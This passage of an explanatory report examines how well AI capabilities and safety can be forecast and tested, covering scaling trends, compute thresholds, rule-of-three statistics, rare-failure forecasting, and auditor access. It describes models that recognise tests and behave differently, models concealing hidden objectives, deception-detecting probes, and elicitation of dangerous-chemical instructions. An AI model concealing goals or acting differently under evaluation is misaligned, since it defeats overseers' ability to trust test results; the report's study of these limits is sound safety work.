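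This explained many of the jumps but did not end the dispute. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on several tasks improved before the accuracy did, but said this did not help them predict when the accuracy would rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two exam-style benchmarks improved only once the training loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small addition models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The models' scores fell into clusters, even with continuous scoring, so whether a model acquires an ability can apparently depend on chance during training.

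The scoring argument is useful to a regulator but not very reassuring. An all-or-nothing score is often the right one for harm, because a model may have to complete every step of a task to cause it. Testers who score each step separately can see a model getting closer to completing the task, provided that they know what the steps are.

### Forecasts of task scores since 2024

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) later showed that partial credit does not always make scores on multiple-choice tests predictable. These scores depend on the probabilities the model assigns to both the right answer and the listed wrong answers. For about 90% of the questions in a science set, the raw log-probability of the right answer was strongly correlated with training computation. The share fell to about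 40% once the researchers compared the right answer with the listed alternatives. Switching to the Brier score, one of the continuous measures recommended in 2023, did not restore the relationship.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, fell as models grew, or showed no trend. Small differences in method also changed the results. On one common-sense test, scores rose and fell irregularly in one research group's data but followed a clean curve in another's. Lourie and colleagues took their data from existing studies of fairly small models, and they think better measurement may solve part of the problem.

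Some newer methods predict more accurately. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that learns how scores tend to change during training. Its average error across 66 tasks was about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula. But it needs a model's scores from earlier in the same training run, so it is more useful for deciding whether to continue a run than for predicting what a model will be able to do before its training starts.

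In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models to estimate the score that 98% of models should stay below for a given amount of computation. They then checked this boundary against models released in the following three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, the boundary kept rising as developers got better results from the same computation. The researchers tested the boundary only within the range of computation that earlier models had covered, so the results are good evidence about ordinary new models but much weaker evidence about a model larger than any before it.

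OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming ability has a related limit. The company used models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The forecasts were accurate for most groups of problems, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest ones. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, because the method works only if the smaller models succeed at least occasionally. Letting each model try many times can reveal rare successes, but it doesn't help with problems that the smaller models never solve. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that the number of attempts affects how predictable the results are.

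### Forecasts against the record

The best-known trend in AI abilities comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on mostly software-related tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

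The horizon's estimated doubling time depends on the year the trend line starts. In METR's January figures, it is about 196 days for a trend starting in 2019, 131 days for 2023 and 89 days for 2024. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using a stricter 80% success rate.

These differences grow quickly. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the forecast for one year later is about 19 hours with the 196-day doubling time, 43 hours with a four-month doubling time, and 92 hours with the 89-day one. It may be impossible to establish which is right with the present tests. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its collection has too few tasks of that length. METR could therefore give only a lower bound of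 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

Below that ceiling, the trends can be roughly checked. METR estimated a time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later. Starting from GPT-5, the 196-day trend would have predicted about 7 hours, and the 89-day trend about 15. Estimates for single models are noisy, and a correction in March 2026 lowered recent ones by up to 20%, but the slower trend's prediction was clearly too low.

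Progress on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve without instructions, was far more abrupt. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% for the leading models around its release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard software. The same day, Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's design for managing the model's memory. On a like-for-like basis, the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7%, and changing the software around the same model closed most of the remaining gap. A forecaster who had only the near-zero scores in March could hardly have drawn a useful trend line from them.

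Experts' forecasts have often been too low as well. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who expected the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, to resist AI for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 soon solved over 25% of them, while earlier models had solved 2%.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records on other questions, to predict progress in AI. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050 and the median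 superforecaster at 2047, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The institute's definition is demanding and covers nearly every mainly non-physical occupation. Rapid progress on benchmarks is some evidence that these dates are too late, but it could also mean that the benchmarks leave out much of what those occupations require.

Even a forecast with a date and a number can be hard to check. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted that by early 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and that agents with simple supporting software would solve 54%. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and at least 59% of the 138 problems audited, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that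 reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now rates the benchmark as flawed. A score near 87% would therefore partly reflect memorised answers or luck with the faulty tests, and would be poor evidence that the forecast of ability was right.

### From a general trend to a particular danger

All these trends combine results from many tasks. Someone who accepts the METR trend can expect agents to handle longer software projects next year, and a government can use that forecast to decide how many testers to hire. But the government can't use it to predict whether the next model will be able to take over a hospital's network, because getting into the network may depend on one skill that the average barely reflects. The model may improve on hundreds of other tasks without acquiring that skill.

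A forecaster could still break the attack down into steps, such as finding a weakness, obtaining a password and moving between machines, and track the success rate for each. If one step has stayed at zero while the others have improved, the whole attack probably won't be feasible soon. If every step is at 90%, it may become feasible quite suddenly, as the table above shows. This method works best for attacks that people already know how to carry out. The success rates are of little use if a model finds a route that the testers didn't list.

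Forecasts can underestimate or overestimate what a new model will be able to do. OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed a decline on a reasoning task where bigger models had previously done worse, so a forecaster who trusted the trend would have been too pessimistic. On the easiest programming exercises, OpenAI's forecast was too optimistic. A regulator planning for a specific danger should ask for a range and for the forecaster's record on similar questions. Whether to act before forecasts improve is a separate decision that depends on the consequences of being wrong.

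### Compute thresholds

Legislators have used a much cruder forecast based on the amount of computation used in training. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so the thresholds are roughly 30 and 300 times as high.

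A compute threshold rests on the prediction that models above it are, on the whole, more capable than those below and therefore deserve closer attention. It does not mark a point at which any known danger appears. Every ability for which Wei and colleagues give a scale appeared below 10²⁵ operations. With an exponent of 0.05, a model at the Californian threshold would have only 11% less reducible loss than a model at the European one.

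Legislators chose this measure for practical reasons. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test. Large training runs are expensive, so the rule does not affect most universities and small companies. A number of operations is also easier to apply than a phrase like "highly capable", although Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders could not verify the number.

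The measure gets weaker as developers learn to do more with the same computation. Suppose the computation needed for some dangerous ability halves every year. A model that needed 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would need only 5 × 10²⁴ in 2026. It would fall below the European threshold but be just as dangerous. Zhang and colleagues' results in mathematics show the same trend in real models. Some of the savings come from better balancing a model's size with its training data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates that the amount saved this way depends on the size of the training run.

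Another problem is that both laws count much of the computation developers use to refine a model before release, but not the computation the finished model uses to answer a question. Kolt and colleagues describe how reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained new abilities as developers increased the computation used for answering. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are a similar case, since the training computation was identical for both.

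A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. According to Kolt and colleagues, the computation used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold each year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, a developer's training computation grows from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about a year and a half, and models that were exceptional when legislators chose the threshold become ordinary.

Defenders of the thresholds reply that they are only a first filter. Crossing one obliges a company to test its model and report on it, but does not establish that the model is dangerous. The AI Act presumes that a model above its threshold has systemic risk, but the provider can argue otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users. It can change the threshold too, but Kolt and colleagues observe that such laws tend not to specify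 what information should lead to a change.

Zhang and colleagues' data give the defenders some support. Among models fresh from their main training run, those trained with more computation quite often scored lower than those trained with less. The best scores that developers reached after refining their models rose much more consistently with computation. Computation is thus a better guide to how capable a model could become with refinement than to what it can do right after its main training, and a regulator deciding which models to examine may well care more about that potential. A threshold based on test scores would measure ability more directly, but it could apply only once the model existed, and a company might be tempted to keep its scores low.

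Much of the disagreement over thresholds is about which models they are meant to catch. A threshold meant to catch the most capable models of the day has to rise as developers use more computation, while one meant to catch any model that could help someone kill fifty people has to fall as training becomes more efficient. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, whereas SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by an absolute amount of harm. On that reading, the European threshold should rise over time and the Californian one should fall.

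## What can tests show about how a model will behave in use?

Once a model exists, developers and outside testers can test it directly instead of extrapolating from earlier models. From the results, they can predict fairly well which ordinary tasks the model will complete, and estimate an upper limit on how often it fails in common ways. Tests are much weaker evidence about failures that happen once in a million uses, and about models that behave differently during tests.

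### Forecasting a single case

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a set of American mathematics competition problems. Someone who knows only that average has to predict the same chance of success on the easiest problem as on the hardest. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to make better predictions by rating what each question demands and comparing the ratings with the model's past performance.

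Researchers wrote guides for rating a question on 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how many small tasks it combines. A separate rating covers how hard the answer is to guess. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally wasn't looking might get a 4 for working out what other people believe and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and the researchers checked how well its ratings agreed with people's.

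A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales would be expected to fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low, which a benchmark average could not show.

To make numerical forecasts, the researchers trained a second, much simpler model, called an assessor, on the ratings and on the tested model's past successes and failures. An assessor's score, known as AUROC, is the probability that it gave a better chance of success to a randomly chosen question the tested model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, as does forecasting the benchmark average for every question. Across 15 models, the assessors averaged 0.84 on questions similar to those they had learned from, 0.81 on new kinds of task, and 0.75 on entirely new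 benchmarks. A language model that the researchers trained to forecast success from the text of the question matched the assessors on similar questions but scored lower, at 0.79, on new kinds of task.

On a new benchmark, the assessor ranks the two questions wrongly about a quarter of the time. That is good enough to help a company decide which requests to pass to a person, but not to promise a patient that a particular answer is right. The assessors' accuracy fell most for the reasoning models, which were also among the strongest in the study. Zhou and colleagues think it fell mainly because the assessors' training questions covered too few of the possible combinations of demands. They also mention a shortage of questions hard enough to make the strongest models fail.

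Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that the method is about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. The closest figure in the 2025 preprint is an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o. AUROC measures how well the assessor ranks questions, not the percentage of its forecasts that were right.

An assessor needs a tested model's answers to thousands of questions, so it cannot forecast what an untrained model will do. The questions were also mostly self-contained and had answers that a computer could mark, so the results provide little evidence about agents that work for hours. The forecasts concern competence, so a high rating for chemistry may suggest that a model could help a poisoner, but it does not measure how often the model would agree to help. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe adding safety to the scales as future work.

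### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A developer may test a model with a few thousand requests before releasing it to people who send billions a day. A harmful answer that never appeared in the tests can then appear in the first hour of use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict such answers from tests that had produced none. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they used the company's models.

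Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so a request that a model refuses once might succeed on the five-hundredth attempt. The researchers therefore estimated each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single response shows the unwanted behaviour. A pass-or-fail test would record two refused requests as identical, even if one had a one-in-a-hundred chance of producing the behaviour and the other had a one-in-a-billion chance.

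Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and these turned out to grow in a regular way as the number of requests increased. Let $p_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ reaches. The researchers' formula then amounts to:

$$-\ln p_n = A\,n^{-k}$$

They estimate the constants $A$ and $k$ from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose one request in a hundred has at least a one-in-a-million chance of getting the harmful answer, and one in a thousand has at least a one-in-ten-thousand chance. The left-hand side has shrunk by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it shrinks by a third again with each further factor of ten, one request in ten thousand will reach about 0.2%, and one in a hundred thousand will reach about 1.7%. Someone who sends a request of that last kind a few dozen times has a fair chance of getting the harmful answer.

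The main experiment tested requests for instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, the figure was 86%. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests, gave too low a forecast 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

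A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%. In most of these tests, the "harmful answer" was also one particular sentence, whose probability the researchers could calculate without generating any text, although a real attacker would accept any wording that worked. In a smaller experiment that counted any response containing a key ingredient, the researchers correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time.

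They also applied the method to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying the model's parameters elsewhere. The forecasts were again useful, but a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when it has access to a company's servers.

The forecasts assume that requests in the test and in use come from the same source and differ only in number. Past requests may represent ordinary customers quite well, but they represent attackers badly because an attacker who fails will change the request. Jones and colleagues tested the method only up to about a thousand times the size of the original test, because checking it against billions of requests would have cost too much.

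### What a clean result proves

Most safety tests are simpler than this. Testers send a fixed list of prompts, count the harmful responses and hope for zero. Suppose the model fails at a true rate $p$ and the tests are independent, so that one result does not affect another. The chance of no failure in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

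Under the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand described for medical trials in 1983, 3/$n$ is a 95% upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ tests without a failure. If the true rate were any higher, all $n$ tests would pass less than 5% of the time. It takes 299 such tests to put the limit at 1% and about 3 million to put it at one in a million. Even a limit of one in a million may be too loose for a popular model, because at a billion requests a day it would allow a thousand failures daily.

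A regulator needs a *likelihood ratio*, not just an upper limit, to work out how much a test result should change her mind. The ratio is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is equally likely either way and so is no evidence. She multiplies the ratio by the odds of danger she gave before the test to get her updated odds.

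Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through an example with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. Suppose that a dangerous model would respond harmfully to 0.1% of such prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%. After 520 clean responses, the likelihood ratio is:

$$\left(\frac{1-0.001}{1-0.0005}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77$$

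A regulator who thought it 50% likely that the model was the dangerous one started with odds of 1 to 1. Her odds are now 0.77 to 1, or a probability of about 43.5%, so she has learned very little.

Finding no failures in the same number of tests is much stronger evidence that a model is acceptable when the suspected failure is common than when it is rare. Throughout this table, the acceptable model fails half as often as the dangerous one.

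| Suspected failure rate | Clean tests needed for a 95% limit at that rate | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean tests | A 50% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.07 | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.77 | 43.5% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.97 | 49.3% |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 0.9997 | 49.99% |

Kaur uses this pattern to calculate when a clean result is strong evidence, meaning that it cuts the odds of danger at least tenfold. If the acceptable rate is half the dangerous rate, a clean result on $n$ prompts meets this standard only when the dangerous rate is above roughly 4.6/$n$. That threshold is about 0.9% with 520 prompts and about one in 22,000 with 100,000. Below that threshold, testers need more prompts or a different kind of evidence.

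A test well above the boundary can be reassuring even if it includes a failure. If the dangerous model fails 1% of the time, it should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure lowers the probability that the model is the dangerous one from 50% to about 13%. This reasoning applies only to questions about rates. If the question is whether the model can write working instructions for a nerve agent at all, one confirmed success proves that it can, while any number of refusals would leave the question open.

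The boundary also depends on what counts as acceptable. If a regulator compares a rate of 0.1% with zero instead of with 0.05%, the same 520 prompts give a ratio of 0.59, and her suspicion falls to about 37%. This evidence is still weak, but a company could make its test look stronger by choosing a convenient comparison.

### When a thousand prompts are not a thousand tests

The arithmetic assumes independent tests, but real collections of prompts often contain many variations on the same request. If a model refuses one request for a bomb recipe, it will probably refuse nine paraphrases. If prompts come in families of ten, with even a weak correlation of 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from about 0.6% to about 1.1%.

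It can also be unclear what a failure rate counts. In its published description of Claude 2, an earlier model, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. But the company had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and for one of the four prompts only about half of the responses were bad. As Kaur points out, readers could work out the failure rate per prompt but not per response, even though customers receive individual responses.

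Skilled attackers can learn more from fewer attempts than a fixed list of prompts allows. Suppose a team of experts would break 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and a 50% suspicion that the model is dangerous falls to 10%. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence about a failure rate of 0.1%. But if the team would also break 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the suspicion only to 40%. So even when a team has a high success rate, its failure is informative only if it breaks acceptable models much less often than dangerous ones.

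These numbers are invented, and real ones are scarce. A laboratory can estimate the first rate by having the team test a model known to have the dangerous ability, but Kaur finds that hardly any laboratories report doing so. The second rate is harder to estimate, because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable. Testers must also count the whole campaign as one test, however many messages it contains, because the experts base each message on the model's response to the previous one.

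Kaur's paper is a preprint from the laboratory of the company APIsec, and its failure rates are assumptions. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and can be checked with a calculator. The claim that no feasible test can certify a model below the boundary applies only to tests that record each response as a pass or a fail. Jones and colleagues got more information from each prompt by measuring how close it came to producing a failure. Their method can give warning of a one-in-100,000 failure after a thousand clean tests, but only if the curve continues.

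### How aviation deals with rare failures

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In large passenger aircraft, a failure that would cause a catastrophe is usually allowed no more than once in a billion (10⁹) flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or about 340 years for a thousand.

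In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, concluded that testing could not establish the reliability of flight-control software at this level. They also considered a popular workaround, in which several teams each write a version of the program and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two versions would very rarely fail together. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and showing that their programs fail independently at such low rates would take as much testing as establishing the software's reliability directly.

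Aviation authorities therefore also rely on other evidence, including how engineers wrote the software, whether each requirement has a matching piece of code, and what happens to the aircraft when a component fails. A developer can send a language model a million prompts far faster than anyone can fly a million hours, so tests can demonstrate quite low failure rates if a computer can judge the responses. But nobody can trace a requirement to particular parameters of a large model as an engineer traces it to lines of code, so developers lack much of the other evidence that aviation authorities use.

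### When the test differs from real use

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate for the kinds of prompt in the test. To apply that limit to real use, a regulator has to assume that real prompts are similar. Suppose 90% of a model's use resembles the test and 10% does not, perhaps because those users write in Welsh. If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the upper limit is 0.1% for the first group, but the tests set no limit for the second. In the worst case, the model fails on every Welsh prompt, so the upper limit for all use is about 10%.

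Kaur compared two popular collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled each other roughly three times as much as they resembled the real requests. This gap is weak evidence against the collections, because most people never ask a chatbot for anything dangerous and the collections were meant to imitate the few who do. Testers would need a large public record of real attacks to find out how accurate the imitation is, and Kaur knows of no such record.

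For a general-purpose model, the mismatch between tests and use is partly unavoidable. People use the model for tasks that nobody listed beforehand, and their problems can be harder or easier than those in the test. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue that testers should measure abilities that many tasks share and forecast from those. Their forecasts scored lower on new benchmarks, and the drop is a fair indication of how much accuracy is lost on unfamiliar tasks.

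A test can also miss a failure because it stops too early or leaves out some of the conditions the model will face in use. A customer-service model might stay polite for ten messages but give in to a user's pressure after fifty. It might also become dangerous only when a company lets it issue refunds as well as write text. Testers can often remove these differences between test and use by copying the real conditions more closely.

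It is harder to correct for a model that behaves differently because it is being tested. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) quotes the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour in response. Using more prompts of the same kind does not correct for this, because it only measures the model's test behaviour more precisely.

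Testing one agent may also fail to reveal what many agents do together. If each of 1,000 agents has a one-in-10,000 chance per day of starting a harmful plan, the chance that at least one does so on a given day is about 10%. If the others tend to copy what they see, the plan can spread to all 1,000. A test of a single agent would miss this because the agent would have no others to copy. Developers can test groups, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly when agents have different models, instructions and owners.

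### Whether tests can rule out a hidden objective

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that testing only a model's outputs cannot verify some safety claims. Their main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objective, meaning an aim that it pursues while appearing to pursue the one its developer gave it. A model that conceals such an aim during every test produces the same test results as a model that never had one. They call a safety claim "fragile" if its evidence does not support it or if nobody independent can repeat the check, though such a claim may still be true.

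If a model conceals a hidden objective perfectly, every test result is equally probable with and without that objective, so each test has a likelihood ratio of 1. A million such tests also have a combined ratio of 1, so they give the regulator no reason to become more or less suspicious.

The argument depends heavily on the word "perfect". If a model with a hidden objective revealed it in 1% of tests, and a model without one never appeared to, 299 clean tests would cut the odds of a hidden objective to about a twentieth of what they were. The argument therefore shows that tests of behaviour cannot prove the absence of a hidden objective and that they lose value as models get better at concealment, but not that they are worthless for today's models, whose skill at concealment testers can also study. Seth and Sankarapu also accept that ordinary tests are sufficient for many other claims, including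 that a model has a certain ability or treats different groups of people alike.

They want testers to add evidence from inside the model. As a model processes text, its network produces many intermediate numbers, called activations. A *linear probe* is a simple statistical classifier trained to recognise a pattern in these activations, such as one that accompanies false answers. In *activation patching*, researchers replace some activations with those from another run and check whether the output changes, which helps them find the parts of the network that cause a behaviour. Researchers can also compare the model before and after safety training to see whether a pattern appeared during that training.

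Seth and Sankarapu cite encouraging results from other groups. In one study, probes distinguished honest from deliberately deceptive answers with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, and detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. Another study found that in models that reason at length, the internal signs of an intention to refuse could collapse just before the final answer, a change nobody could have seen from the answer alone.

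Those rates are impressive for an experiment, but most of the probe's alarms would be false if deception were rare in use. Suppose 100 answers in a million are deceptive. The probe flags 95 to 99 of them and about 10,000 honest answers, so about 99% of its alarms are false. It could still narrow down what a person has to read. A probe also learns from examples of deception that researchers already have, so it may miss forms they didn't think to include.

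In a third study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. By their account, the teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team that had neither those tools nor access to the data. The result is therefore stronger evidence for wide access than for the tools themselves.

The methods also have more basic weaknesses. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron helps represent several concepts and rarely has one clear meaning. Sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating these mixtures, did worse than simple probes in several recent studies, although researchers had hoped they would solve the problem. Even a probe that works reliably may be detecting something that merely accompanies deception. A developer that has to pass a probe test could also, deliberately or not, train a model that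 passes without being any more honest.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge most of this and propose a trial. A company would state a specific claim, such as that its model refuses to help make biological weapons, and an outside body would try to reproduce all three kinds of internal evidence in a secure computing environment. The body would set the pass marks beforehand and publish the result even if the attempt failed. They think part of this is feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that secure environments cannot yet run the full set of tests on the largest models.

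Seth and Sankarapu's paper, like Kaur's, is a preprint from a company laboratory (Lexsi Labs), and some of it rests on their own judgement. They compared 21 laws and policies and concluded that independent checkers usually lack the access needed to obtain the required evidence, but they checked only four of the 21 against the original texts. The logical point about concealment does not depend on that comparison. Researchers at universities and non-profit organisations have reached similar conclusions about access, but the agreement is not fully independent, because Seth and Sankarapu took their levels of access from a 2024 paper led by Stephen Casper of MIT, who also worked on two of the proposals for deeper access described next.

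### How much auditors can see

Seth and Sankarapu distinguish four levels of access. Auditors with *behavioural* access can only use the model. "Outside-the-box" access adds documents about the model, grey-box access adds some of its internal numbers, and white-box access lets auditors inspect the whole model. When they compare laws, Seth and Sankarapu add a fifth level above these, "state-embedded" access.

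Documents and internal numbers are different kinds of help, and an auditor may have plenty of one and none of the other. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, therefore treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate matters. They then combine the first two into three levels:

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information supplied | When it might be suitable |
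|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send requests and read the responses, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities of words | Substantial | Models with much greater abilities than before |
| AL3, white-box | Examine all internals and train the model further | Comprehensive | Very large advances, or when the decision to release depends on the result |

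An evaluator's level of access to a model determines which of the methods in this section they can use. Anyone with black-box access can count failures. Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a rare response without generating it, which requires the word probabilities that grey-box access provides. Training a probe requires the model's activations. Full white-box access also lets an evaluator retrain the model to bring out abilities it does not normally display.

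Black-box access varies in quality. A company's filters may block a dangerous response before the evaluator sees it, so the test measures the filters and reveals little about the model. Evaluators can learn more from a version that the company has not trained to refuse. The time available also varies. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the longest evaluations they describe take more than 20 working days.

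Companies have reasons to withhold this access. A model's word probabilities can reveal details of its design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry one firm's secrets to another. A version of the model that never refuses requests would be useful to a criminal who stole it. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage these risks with temporary accounts, restricted software and the confidentiality rules that other industries use. They are more cautious about techniques for analysing a model without exposing it, which are still too slow or cumbersome for routine work on large models.

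The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues link their three levels of access to phrases in the code, from "best practice" for black-box access to "more innovative" processes for white-box access. On their reading, current best practice would be the level of access that lets evaluators learn the least.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine the whole company. Auditors would examine the model and how the company trains it, protects it from theft and uses it internally, and they would interview staff. The first of the proposal's four levels of assurance corresponds to the best current practice. The second, which they recommend soon for the most advanced developers, relies less on the company's own statements. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out serious deception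 by the company, which is different from deception by its model. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

Under the proposal, an audit would also list the conditions on which its findings depend, and the findings would lapse when those conditions changed. This fits the evidence on testing well, because a clean result describes one version of a model with particular instructions and tools, and a company can change any of these quickly. Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems and may gain from more auditing, but the case for letting findings lapse does not depend on who performs the audits.

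### Safety claims that others can check

Outsiders often cannot tell how strong a company's evidence is, because they do not know what testing it did. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result for which the company gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of tests. "We observed no harmful responses" could describe a test of 50 prompts or 50,000. If the company instead wrote "No harmful responses to 520 independent prompts, so a 95% upper limit of 0.57% for prompts of this kind", a regulator could see what the test was able to detect, and the report would be only one line longer.

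Vishwarupe and colleagues at the University of Oxford describe an "evidential inversion": researchers routinely publish the code and data behind a modest claim about recognising images, while the claim that a powerful model is safe to release may be supported by only a paragraph of prose. They propose that NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, should require authors to list each safety claim and the evidence behind it. Authors would have to publish the evidence if doing so is safe. If publication is dangerous, independent reviewers would examine the evidence in confidence. If that is also impossible, authors could mention the finding but not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

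The last rule is the most useful part of the proposal, because it lets a company keep its secrets but not claim full credit for evidence that nobody else has seen. Its reach is limited because companies publish many of their most important safety claims in their own reports, rather than in papers that a conference can reject. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026 with a technical report, a risk assessment and outside evaluations. However, the company had blacked out key sections, and independent researchers could not repeat the tests that mattered most.

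Publishing test prompts can also make the tests less reliable. As with the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, the prompts can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recognise them without behaving any better elsewhere. Kaur suggests that independent bodies should keep some tests secret and control who may use them. Outsiders could not inspect the secret tests, but they could compare a model's results on them with its results on the public ones. If a model refuses nearly every public prompt but far fewer of the secret ones, it has probably learned to refuse those particular public prompts.

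## Can control over an AI system be proved in advance?

Tests cover only the situations that testers tried, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every situation that meets its assumptions. Engineers routinely prove that simple machines are controllable before building them, but those proofs do not apply to trained models. Computer scientists have proved that no single method can determine whether an arbitrary program is safe, and some conclude that nobody can guarantee control over advanced AI. However, this result does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe.

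### Controllability in engineering

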